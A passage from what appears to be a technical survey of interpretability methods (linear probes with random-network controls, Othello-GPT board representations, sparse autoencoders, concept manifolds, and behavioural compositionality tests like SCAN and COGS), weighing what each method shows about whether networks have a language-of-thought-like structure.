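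Researchers can design a control for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled labels.

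Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property. This is reasonable if "encodes" means that a simple probe can extract it. But high selectivity doesn't show that the network learned to encode the property, because simple probes can also extract properties from untrained networks.

### What a random network makes readable

Suppose a network's input is a number $x$ and we want to read off its absolute value. No single multiple of $x$ works for both positive and negative inputs. But suppose one unit outputs $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and another outputs $-x$ when $x$ is negative and 0 otherwise. Their sum is the absolute value. The units need no training for this purpose. Weighted sums of hundreds of random units like these can approximate a very wide range of functions of the input.

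Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, apply this classical result to probing. Suppose we want to read $k$ quantities, such as the positions of objects in a picture, from $d$ random features. With probability at least $1-\delta$, some linear readout has a mean squared error of at most $\epsilon$ as long as

$$d \geq \frac{kK^2R^2}{\epsilon\delta}$$

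where $K$ is a limit on the size of each feature and $R$ measures how complicated the quantities are as functions of the input. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of features that the formula requires. The theorem applies only to quantities for which $R$ is finite, and for a complicated one the required number could be far larger than any real network.

Kutluozen and colleagues simulated this at realistic sizes. They picked random points in a square, scrambled each point's two coordinates with 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the results into a small network. They left one version of the network with random weights, trained others to output the coordinates, and scored linear probes on each with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Once the random network was about 100 units wide, its $R^2$ was close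 to 1, so a linear probe's score no longer distinguished it from a trained network.

Trained and random networks did differ when Kutluozen and colleagues reversed the prediction and predicted the activations from the coordinates. Suppose a network has 100 features with equal variance, of which two are the coordinates and the other 98 are unrelated to them. A probe can read the coordinates perfectly, so the forward $R^2$ is 1. But the coordinates account for only 2 percent of the variation in the activations, so the reverse $R^2$ is 0.02. In their simulation, the reverse $R^2$ of the random network levelled off near 0.2. A network trained with a penalty on large weights reached 0.99, and one trained without the penalty reached 0.78 at the largest width, although both trained networks had a forward $R^2$ of 1.

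Kutluozen and colleagues say that a network has a linear world model of some quantities if its activations are mostly a linear function of them. They use three diagnostics for this, the first of which is reverse $R^2$. The second, spectral concentration, measures whether the directions in which the activations vary most are linear functions of the quantities. The third tests a probe under a different condition from the one it was trained under. Low scores rule out a linear world model, but high scores do not prove that there is one.

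They then tested image models on cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, each drawn in two visual styles. A well-tuned probe recovered the positions from DINOv3 with an $R^2$ of 0.91, compared with 0.66 for the same architecture with random weights. The reverse scores differed by a larger factor, at 0.19 and 0.02, but DINOv3 still reached only about a third of the highest reverse score that the variation in its activations allowed. Its spectral concentration was 0.26, against 0.03 for the random version. When the researchers trained a probe on one style and tested it on the other, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random version.

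So training gave the model structure that a random network lacks, but its activations mostly encode things other than these positions. Results were similar for photographs of faces. The positions were easier to read from larger versions of DINOv3 but accounted for a smaller share of the variation in their activations. The diagnostics can mislead, however. On one set of images of simple shapes, the random DINOv3 had a reverse $R^2$ of 0.61 and the trained one only 0.09. Kutluozen and colleagues explain that a random network can stay close to the raw pixels, which in very plain images already depend heavily on position, size and colour.

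Another of their results bears on binding. A linear probe could read the geometry of a single drawn face from DINOv3 almost perfectly. When a drawing contained two faces, the $R^2$ for each property stayed below about 0.45, and a single linear readout could not reliably match properties to faces. The model may still bind them nonlinearly, but the ability to decode a property of one object doesn't guarantee the ability to decode which of two objects has it.

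Language models also have wide, nonlinear layers, so researchers should compare a probe's score with its score on an untrained network of the same design, as Hewitt and Manning did. However, the numbers from the drawings do not carry over to language models. The position of a dolphin in a drawing is a fairly smooth function of the pixels, but whether a sentence is true is not a smooth function of its words in any obvious sense, so random features may be far less helpful.

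Reverse $R^2$ is also harder to interpret for text. It requires a list of quantities, and nobody has a complete list of what a language model represents. If a model handles topics as varied as cooking, law and football, each will account for little of its variation. This wouldn't count against a language of thought, since a word can be part of a book while making up very little of its text. Kutluozen and colleagues leave language models to future work.

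### Whether the architecture guarantees fixed directions

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, explain the success of probes differently. Today's language models are transformers, which pass information through fixed matrices at some steps. One such matrix converts the final activation into a score for every item in the model's vocabulary. Others carry information from one word's activation to another's. Saurez and colleagues call these steps linear interfaces, and argue that any feature the model uses through one must lie in the same subspace, or set of directions, in every context. The feature for France would then use the same directions in a sentence about Paris as in one about Marseille. If this were right, the architecture would guarantee that features reuse the same directions across contexts, which would remove one obstacle to stable content.

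The core of the proof is that if one weighted sum, with weights $w$, gives the same score in every context that concerns France, then the activations in those contexts can differ only in ways that $w$ ignores. For example, the weights (1, 0) give the activations (1, 5) and (1, −3) the same score of 1, because they use only the first number, which is the same in both.

The proof assumes what it needs to show. Saurez and colleagues apply the theorem only to features they call communicable, which they define as features that a single weighted sum can recover in all contexts. If a model used one direction for France in travel writing and an unrelated one in football reports, and no single weighted sum recovered France in both, the theorem would not apply to France. So the theorem doesn't establish which features have fixed directions, or whether any interesting ones do.

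The interface also restricts the definition less than it seems to. The definition allows any weighted combination of the vocabulary scores, including combinations that the model never computes. A vocabulary usually has many more items than an activation has numbers, so these combinations can normally reproduce any weighted sum of those numbers. For the final layer, decoding through the interface is then equivalent to decoding with a linear probe. A random network wide enough to pass a forward probe would also satisfy the definition, at least approximately, although its architecture has not forced it to learn any concept. The theorem is therefore compatible with the findings of Kutluozen and colleagues, but gives no reason to draw stronger conclusions from a successful probe.

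Saurez and colleagues also trained small transformers to divide numbers modulo 97, replacing the usual linear output step with a nonlinear one. One model reached about 95 percent accuracy, although a linear probe on its activations reached only about 20 percent. In other runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. They conclude that linear readouts force models to use directions, while nonlinear readouts only allow it. But ordinary transformers have nonlinear steps inside every layer, so a feature that only those steps use should not have to be a direction either. Saurez and colleagues accept a similar exception for the step that determines which words the model copies information from.

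Their remaining experiments give better evidence for fixed directions than the theorem does. They took the activation for the word "France" and, without further training, used it as a direction for recognising descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In the language model LLaMA3-8B, this method chose correctly among five countries 83 percent of the time and among six emotions 52 percent of the time. These scores come from the best of the model's many attention heads, the components that move information between words, and picking the best one probably inflates them. Still, they are far above chance and suggest that the model uses some of the same directions whether a country is named or described. Whether those directions stay the same across larger changes of context is a separate empirical question.

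### One board, three vocabularies

The board game Othello shows how much a decoding result can depend on the researcher's labels. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc's colour therefore depends on many earlier moves.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves like "F5 D6 C3" from 20 million randomly played games. They didn't give it the rules or any information about a board. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when the training data excluded all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

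Li and colleagues then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20 percent on the trained network, compared with about 27 to 29 percent on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7 percent on the trained network, but only to about 25 percent on the random one. Othello-GPT's activations have 512 numbers, many more than the random network in the simulation needed, so random features evidently do not make every quantity readable at this width. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

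A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by colour. Linear probes with these labels reach 99 percent accuracy.

The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. For an occupied square, let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc is black exactly when $m \times t = 1$. Now suppose the activation contains $m$ and $t$ along two separate directions. A linear probe for "mine" only needs to read $m$. A linear probe for "black" needs a sum $am + bt + c$ that is positive when $m$ and $t$ are equal and negative when they differ. Adding the two positive cases gives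 $2c > 0$, but adding the two negative cases gives $2c < 0$, so no such sum exists. A probe with a hidden layer can decode "black" because it can compute the product $m \times t$.

The representation that Li and colleagues had considered nonlinear was thus linear under labels they hadn't tried. A linear probe's failure may reflect a poor choice of labels as much as the network's encoding. "Mine" and "theirs" probably suit this network because they make the rule for legal moves the same for both colours, so one computation can serve both players.

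The new labels also complicate the claim of stable content, because we can't tell whether a direction's content is stable until we decide how to describe it. The direction for "mine" on square E4 goes with a black disc on one turn and a white disc on the next, much as "my coat" refers to different coats depending on who is speaking. Its content changes every turn if we describe it as the disc's colour, but stays the same throughout the game if we describe it as the disc belonging to the player about to move.

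A probe might also be accurate even if the network doesn't represent the board. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a probe could in principle recover the list of moves from the activations and work out the board itself by applying the rules of Othello. This worry is more serious for the probe with a hidden layer than for the linear one, because working out which discs have changed colour requires more than a weighted sum of the moves. Neither probe can show that the network uses the board.

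Interventions can show that a model uses the information a probe decodes. Li and colleagues edited the activations until their probe decoded a different disc on one square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Nanda and colleagues could control the predictions by adding vectors to the activations. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found further support for the hypothesis using another method. The evidence that Othello-GPT has and uses information about the board is strong, although the evidence of use comes mostly from the edits.

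The third vocabulary treats the board as squares bound to colours. A standard linear probe has a separate direction for each of the three labels on each of the 64 squares, 192 in all, and nothing in it connects "mine on A1" with "mine on A2". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe in which each square has a role vector $r_s$ and each of the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty" has a filler vector $f_c$. A learned matrix $M$ turns the activation into a grid $G$, and the score for a label on a square is

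$$r_s^\top G f_c$$

which is the unbinding operation of a tensor product representation.

The 192 directions follow from this smaller set of parts. Each number in the grid is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. For a given square and label, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the grid, and so it is also a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. Its weights are

$$w_{s,c} = M^\top(r_s \otimes f_c)$$

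with the product written out as a list. This is exactly a linear probe's direction, and there is one for every pair of square and label. Lee and colleagues found that these derived directions closely matched the ones they had trained separately.

The factored probe is also smaller. The ordinary probe has 192 × 512 = 98,304 weights. The factored probe has 3,328 + 6 + 53,248 = 56,582, from 52 numbers for each square, 2 for each label, and a matrix that maps 512 numbers to a 52 by 2 grid. Both probes reach 99 percent accuracy.

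Much of this saving is unrelated to binding. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so three labels need just two directions per square, as Lee and colleagues explain. An ordinary probe without the redundant directions would have 128 × 512 = 65,536 weights, and the factored probe is only about 14 percent smaller. Sharing the label vectors doesn't restrict the probe, because with a separate role dimension for every square it can express any square's two directions using the same label vectors. The only restriction is that 64 squares must share 52 dimensions.

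Lee and colleagues tested whether any compressed probe would do as well as the factored one. When they used a general compression method to shrink the ordinary probe to the size of the factored probe, it reached only 85 percent accuracy. This result favours the factored probe, but they trained that probe for accuracy and compressed the ordinary one after training. Training a compressed probe from scratch would have been a fairer comparison.

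### Whether the structure is in the network, the game or the probe

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues weakens the evidence that the network has the factored structure. They replaced Othello-GPT's activations with an artificial code that gives each of the 192 pairs of square and state its own random vector and represents a board as the sum of 64 of them. In this code, "mine on A1" and "mine on A2" have no part in common. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to this kind of scheme. The factored probe still reached 99 percent accuracy on this code, so its accuracy on Othello-GPT cannot show that the network reuses a representation of "mine" across squares.

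The vectors for the squares are more informative. In the probe trained on Othello-GPT, about 60 percent of each square's nearest neighbours in vector space were also its neighbours on the board, far more than with the artificial code. Row and column distances explained 54 percent of the variation in how similar the square vectors were, compared with 24 percent for the artificial code and 3 percent for boards on which every square had a random colour. The form of the probe therefore accounts for very little of this geometry, the patterns of real games account for some of it, and the rest seems to come from the network.

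But this geometry shows only that the network treats nearby squares as similar, and it could do so without combining a square with a colour. The vectors also aren't unique, since a matching change to $M$ can cancel a change to the square vectors and leave every score the same. Edits based on the factored probe changed the model's predicted moves almost perfectly, but so did edits based on the ordinary linear probe, so interventions don't settle the matter. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT itself represents the board as a tensor product, and their evidence supports this caution.

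### Which of the five claims decoding supports

Decoding gives good evidence for separability if the probe is clearly more accurate than probes trained on a suitable control task and on an untrained network. This evidence applies only to the labels tested. In Othello-GPT, for example, "mine" is linearly separable but "black" is not.

The evidence that networks reuse parts is weaker. A probe that works in a new visual style, or on descriptions that never name the country, suggests that a network uses similar directions in different wholes. The same kind of test can support the claim that content is stable, but only across the contexts researchers have tried and under a particular description of that content. Fitting a factored probe adds little evidence, because it fits a code with no shared parts just as well.

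On binding, decoding can show that a network distinguishes two arrangements of the same items, provided that the probe's labels distinguish them too. The Othello probes decode what is on each square, so they can tell apart two boards with the same discs in different places. They cannot show whether the network builds its encodings of the two boards from the same parts. Decoding alone is no evidence for structure-sensitive processing, because a probe measures only the activations it reads, not what later layers do with them. In Othello, the evidence that later layers respond to the arrangement of discs comes from interventions.

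The Othello model tracks what is on each square, represents nearby squares similarly, and chooses moves that fit the layout. An internal map of the board could support all of this, so the results, including those from the interventions, don't require an inner sentence such as "my disc is on E4".

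## Feature dictionaries: what unsupervised methods assume about concepts

A probe can only find properties that a researcher has thought to label, which is why Li and colleagues missed Othello-GPT's simpler encoding of discs as "mine" and "theirs". Sparse autoencoders need no labels, so they might find the concepts a network uses without anyone having to guess them first, but they rely on assumptions about what form those concepts take.

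### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of coefficients $f$, one for each entry in the dictionary. The decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximation of the activation:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so every entry is either off or active to some positive degree. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one entry, a direction in activation space. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the general form of the loss that training minimises. With the simplest penalty it is

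$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second grows with the coefficients, and $\lambda$ determines how much this matters.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the dictionary has three entries: "blue" is (1, 0), "square" is (0, 1) and "round" is (0, −1). The encoder uses the same three vectors as weights, with no biases. For the activation (3, 4), it computes 3, 4 and −4, and ReLU turns the −4 into 0. The decoder adds 3 × (1, 0) and 4 × (0, 1) and gets back (3, 4). The error is 0, so if $\lambda$ is 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. Switching off "blue" would reduce the penalty by 0.3 but add a squared error of 9.

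Real dictionaries are much larger. Leask and colleagues used dictionaries of up to 98,304 entries to study GPT-2, a small language model whose activations have 768 numbers.

### Assumptions in the equations

These equations contain three assumptions: the decoder can only add entries together, the penalty favours descriptions with few active entries, and the dictionary is the same for every input. In the additive model that Costa and Tolooshams (2026) describe in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, the input determines which entries are active and how strongly, but not their directions.

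The fourth assumption, that each entry has one meaning, comes from the names researchers give the entries. A name can be wrong because the entry is active when the concept is absent, or because it is inactive when the concept is present. Researchers usually check for the first problem, by reading passages on which the entry is active. Anthropic checked for the second by having its model Claude search a large sample of text for passages about a given concept. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that the names fitted imperfectly, and that several entries sometimes seemed to cover a broad topic together.

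The preference for few active entries can also work against reuse. If the example dictionary gains a fourth entry, "blue square", with the direction (0.6, 0.8), a coefficient of 5 on this entry alone rebuilds (3, 4) exactly, and the penalty falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The loss is therefore lower with the memorised combination than with its two reusable parts. Leask and colleagues point out that with three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might learn six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape, but a large one might learn nine, one for each coloured shape.

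Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary entries of a first, and an entry for Einstein broke down into entries for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They also found that small dictionaries missed some information altogether, since adding some entries from a larger dictionary improved their reconstructions. They doubt that a dictionary of any size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible concepts, and they advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task.

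If "blue" is a separate entry at one dictionary size and part of "blue square" at another, the difference comes from the researcher's settings, because the network is the same. This makes it hard to use a dictionary as evidence about the network's own atomic concepts.

### Which concepts each type can find

Researchers use several types of encoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type can isolate only concepts with a certain shape in activation space.

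An entry in a ReLU autoencoder works like a linear probe, because it is active wherever a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose activations lie at 0 for cold water, 1 for lukewarm and 3 for hot. An entry that is inactive at 0 and active at 1 must have a positive weight, so it is also active at 3, and no single entry can be active only for lukewarm water. JumpReLU, a variant in which coefficients must exceed a learned minimum, has the same limitation. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients, so whether an entry is active also depends on the other coefficients.

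| Type | Where an entry is active | What this assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | Where it is among the $k$ strongest entries | Concepts differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Distance separates the concepts |

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE as an alternative. Each of its entries has a typical example, which is a point in activation space, and the entry is more active the closer an activation is to that point. The coefficients must add up to 1, but the number of active entries can vary.

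They first tested the four types on artificial clusters of points that stood in for concepts. They scored entries with F1, which is 1 if an entry is active on all of a concept's points and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but no more than 0.5 on one that it couldn't. TopK did rather poorly on both clusters, while SpaDE's best entries scored 1 on both. In another test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK rebuilt each cluster well only if $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so no small $k$ suited all of them.

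The differences carried over to trained networks. In a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, the concepts were parts of speech. SpaDE's best entries matched them perfectly, while those of ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. In the image model DINOv2, SpaDE had the best-matching entries for all ten image classes, and a few matched perfectly, including those for French horns and gas pumps.

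So if one type of autoencoder fails to find a concept, that is weak evidence that the network lacks it. But SpaDE also makes assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues note that it can split a concept into special cases, and that they studied only concepts that exclude one another, as "noun" excludes "verb". That restriction matters for a language of thought because a sentence about cats chasing dogs involves several concepts at once.

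### Why a day of the week is not like a word

Some concepts vary continuously, so they fit badly into any list of separate entries. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Engels, Michaud and colleagues, shows that language models represent some concepts as circles. The best-known example is the days of the week. Models use these circles for addition that wraps around, such as working out which day comes four days after Saturday. When the researchers moved an activation along the circle, the model's answer changed as predicted.

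If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, two perpendicular directions are enough to describe every position, but neither direction represents a day. A feature dictionary could instead have one entry per day, which looks more like a vocabulary. But the vectors for Tuesday and Thursday lie at equal angles on either side of Wednesday's, so their sum points exactly at Wednesday and is about 1.25 times as long as Wednesday's vector. Words don't combine this way, since listing "Tuesday" and "Thursday" does not express "Wednesday".

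Seven entries for the days of the week also leave out the points between them. Anthropic's update gives the example of midnight on Tuesday, which a model might place between Tuesday and Wednesday. Colours raise the same problem, since any choice of how many entries to put between red and yellow would be arbitrary.

Researchers call such curved shapes manifolds. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found them in the language model Llama 3.1-8B for concepts including days, colours, temperatures and years. Moving an activation gradually from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's predictions gradually too. They then examined how five types of autoencoder represent these shapes.

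An autoencoder could capture a manifold compactly, using a small group of entries that are all active along its whole length, as two perpendicular directions can describe a circle. It could also shatter the manifold, with each entry covering its own short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues mostly found a mixture they call dilution, in which many partly redundant entries overlap. The reconstructions kept improving well after the number of entries exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. Together the entries contained all the information, but the shape could not be seen from any single one. In a simulation with known manifolds, autoencoders came closest to compact capture with about four active entries, so the fragmentation depends partly on the autoencoder's settings.

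The entries for years show that fragments can be word-like. Some were active for years ending in the same digit, and others carried information about the decade. A "7" that recurs in 1987 and 1997 is a reusable part, much like a digit in a written number.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) offer perhaps the best defence of dictionaries in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters are already in the line. Ten dictionary entries responded to position in the line. One, for example, was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variation. Two or three neighbouring entries were active at a time, and combining them reconstructed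 the curve closely. When the researchers shifted the activation to the point on the curve for a different count, the model broke the line in a different place.

A linear probe could also predict the count, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, although the counts lie along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues had started with probes and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They learned what to look for from the dictionary. But they describe its many small pieces as a "complexity tax", and found some steps easier to understand as movements of the whole curve. For instance, to detect the end of a line of text, the model rotates the curve for the current count until it aligns with the curve for the line's width.

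Manifolds don't necessarily refute the linear representation hypothesis. Anthropic argues that what matters is whether representations of different features add together, and whether scaling a representation changes only its intensity. A circle can meet both conditions. Each point on it defines a direction with a fixed meaning, but there are infinitely many of these directions and no reason to prefer seven of them. This makes it hard to defend the idea that directions are the network's words. Discrete parts are among the properties that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues look for in a language of thought, whereas a count represented by a position on a curve varies continuously.

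### Treating each word separately

The autoencoders described so far encode each activation on its own, without regard to the ones before it. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show what this implies about a text. The total loss is a sum with one term for each position. Minimising a sum of penalties is equivalent to maximising a product of probabilities, so the penalty amounts to assuming that

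$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

where $z_t$ is the list of coefficients at position $t$ and $R$ is the sparsity penalty. A product like this describes independent events, such as coin tosses. If an entry for Harry Potter is active at one word, that makes it no more likely to be active at the next. All the factors have the same form, so the formula also implies that the number of active entries doesn't tend to grow as a text goes on.

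Neither implication fits the activations of the two language models they examined. The number of dimensions needed to describe an activation rose steadily through a text, and the preceding 500 activations could account for up to 80 percent of the variance of the next one. Some of that variance would be accounted for by chance, because 500 unrelated vectors span a good part of a space with a few thousand dimensions. But the activations were much more structured than artificial data with no change over time.

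However, the assumption is only a preference, so an autoencoder can keep the Harry Potter entry active for ten words in a row if this improves the reconstruction. Each activation also contains information that the network has carried over from earlier words. The assumption might therefore do little harm even if it is false, so we have to look at what dictionaries miss in practice.

Lubana and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a predictable part, built from earlier activations, and a novel part, described with an ordinary sparse code. Only the novel part has to be independent of what came before. Temporal Feature Analysis reconstructed activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B about as well as the best ordinary autoencoders did.

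In stories, ordinary codes mostly grouped words by spelling, for example one "and" with another, while predictable codes grouped words that belonged to the same event. Lubana and colleagues also used sentences like "The old man the boat", where most readers first take "the old man" as a phrase, but "man" is a verb. Clusters of ordinary codes matched the misleading reading, and clusters of predictable codes matched the correct one. This is suggestive, but similarity between codes is much less than a parse. We can't tell from it which word is the subject, or whether the model uses the grouping.

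To test whether the model used the representations, the researchers had it read long random walks over a small network of words, from which it learned which words were neighbours. They then replaced the representation of the last word with that of another word. This changed the model's predictions as expected for four of the nine words when they used predictable codes, and for none when they used the other codes.

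The remedy gives only a partial dictionary. The predictable part makes up roughly three quarters of the reconstruction's size, but nothing limits how many entries it uses, so it does not come as a short list of named concepts. The novel part yields readable entries of the usual kind, though Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that even this part may not be independent over time.

### Whether a complete dictionary would explain the network

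Many researchers hoped that better and larger dictionaries would describe a whole network. This hope depends on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis, which says that all of a network's representations are directions and that each of these directions has a single meaning people can understand. If both claims were true, researchers could list every direction, check the list for dangerous ones such as an intention to deceive, and be confident that they had missed nothing. The hypothesis resembles a language of thought with directions in place of mental words.

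One problem is that there may be no natural list of concepts. "Dog" seems like a simple concept, but so does "greyhound", and nothing determines whether a network should have one direction for dogs, two or hundreds. A large enough dictionary could have an entry for every activation in its training data, and so reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining anything.

Some directions may also have a clear function but no meaning that a reader could find in the text. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and the counter doesn't stand for anything in the program's input. Similarly, a direction might indicate to later layers that a noun is plural, even though the passages that activate it most strongly seem to be about something narrower. To find out what such a direction does, we have to study the computation it belongs to.

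A fundamental objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. A chess program may choose one move over another because it searched thousands of continuations and the first move came out better on average. The choice has a reason, but no single state in the program represents that reason. Not every rule can be explicit, either. If a program looks up the rule for how knights move, something must apply that rule. If applying it takes another explicit rule, something must apply that one too, so at some point the knowledge has to lie in how the system works.

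This last argument counts against the idea that a list of directions, however long, would fully describe what a network knows. It doesn't count against a language of thought as such, since Fodor and Pylyshyn's machine that turns "P and Q" into P contains explicit sentences but need not contain one stating the rule.

One reply is that the missing entries are simply rare. Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 13 million features, some of which stood for San Francisco neighbourhoods. Claude also knows about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city, which suggests that at least a hundred times as many features remain to be found. But this inference holds only if everything Claude knows has its own feature, which is the point in dispute.

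A more convincing reply drops the claim that dictionaries are complete. Networks can encode many things as directions without encoding everything that way, and the line-breaking study shows that a dictionary can lead researchers to a mechanism even when its entries are not the mechanism's natural parts. On this view, a dictionary can show that a network represents something dangerous, but it can't show that the network doesn't.

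### A vocabulary without a grammar

Even a complete list of concepts would not show how they combine, because adding their directions together loses their order. The sum is the same for a duck sitting on a capybara as for a capybara sitting on a duck. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024), which gives this example, discusses ways a network could keep the order.

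The network could multiply the upper animal's vector by one fixed matrix, $A$, and the lower animal's by another, $B$, before adding them:

$$r = A\,x_{\text{upper}} + B\,x_{\text{lower}}$$

This keeps the two scenes distinct, but an autoencoder trained on such activations would probably learn two entries for "duck", one for $A$ times the duck vector and one for $B$ times it. If the matrices are random, the two entries are nearly perpendicular, so they look unrelated. Wattenberg and Viégas call them echo features. The dictionary then distinguishes the scenes but doesn't show that the same duck appears in both. We would need to know the matrices to recover that. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to unrelated atoms for John as lover and John as loved. Here the unrelated atoms would come from the method, even though the network had reused its representation of the duck. Whether real networks produce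 many echo features is an open question.

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, try to add some structure by letting entries multiply. Leaving out terms for three entries at a time, their decoder is

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij}$$

where $z_i$ is the coefficient of entry $i$, $a_i$ is its direction, and $b_{ij}$ is an extra direction for the pair. If "star" and "coffee" are both active, their product adds a vector that neither contributes alone, which can stand for Starbucks. What "star" adds to the reconstruction now depends on what else is active, so the dictionary is no longer fixed in the original sense. A dictionary of 16,384 entries has about 134 million pairs, too many to learn separately, so all the pairs share a small number of patterns.

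Across four language models, single entries from PolySAE predicted labels such as a text's topic or language about 8 percent better on average. The strength of the learned interaction between two entries barely correlated (0.06) with how often they occurred together. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 interactions for how well each matched the combined concept, and 12 percent scored above 0.9.

These results do not show that the networks themselves combine concepts by multiplication. If activations contained important products that ordinary decoders miss, PolySAE should have reconstructed the activations better, but its error was lower in only three of 12 comparisons. Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 towards combined concepts, such as the Keystone pipeline from "Canada" and "oil", and PolySAE beat an ordinary autoencoder on 21 of 27. But they steered by adding the two entries' ordinary directions,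 so the experiment did not test the product terms.

"Starbucks" is also an odd example of compositional meaning, because nobody could work out what the name refers to from "star", "coffee" and a general rule. A product term that stores this meaning is more like a dictionary entry for an idiom than a rule of grammar.

Multiplication does not by itself record who did what to whom. Suppose the entries for "cats", "dogs", "subject" and "object" all have a coefficient of 1 for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". The products of "cats" and "subject" and of "dogs" and "subject" are then 1 for both sentences. PolySAE's decoder receives the same coefficients each time, so it must return the same reconstruction, whatever product terms it uses. A tensor product avoids this by pairing each word only with its own role. PolySAE could distinguish the sentences only if its encoder had different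 entries for them, such as one for cats as subject and another for cats as object, but then the entries would bind words to roles without any need for multiplication.

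## Tests of compositionality in behaviour and in activations

Unlike a system that has memorised whole expressions, a system that combines parts by rule should handle familiar parts in new combinations. Researchers can check this without looking inside a network, so for a long time they tested compositionality mainly through behaviour.

### Two tests that networks failed

The best-known test is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018. A network has to translate commands into sequences of actions, such as "walk left" into TURN_LEFT WALK. One of the four verbs, "jump", appears in the training data only on its own, while the other three also appear in many longer commands. The network must then carry out commands like "jump twice". Russin and colleagues report that the networks in the original study got about 1.2 percent of these right. The same networks were nearly perfect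 when Lake and Baroni divided the commands between training and test at random, so they had learned the task but could not extend it to a verb they had seen only on its own. People do well on a version of the same test.

In COGS, a test that Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, a network must turn an English sentence into a representation of its meaning. McCoy and colleagues give the example of networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence and often made errors when it was the object. This is close to the failure of systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted.

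Russin and colleagues' explanation is that standard training prepares a network for test examples drawn from the same distribution as the training examples, and "jump twice" comes from outside it. Nothing in the training data forces the network to treat "jump" like the other verbs, but a designer can build in that assumption. In a modified network, one stream of processing chose which word of the command to attend to, and another translated that word into an action. The network could then handle "jump twice" as two familiar problems, how to carry out "twice" and how to translate "jump", and accuracy rose to 78.4 percent. A network based on a similar principle reached 98.8 percent.

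### What meta-learning and large models changed

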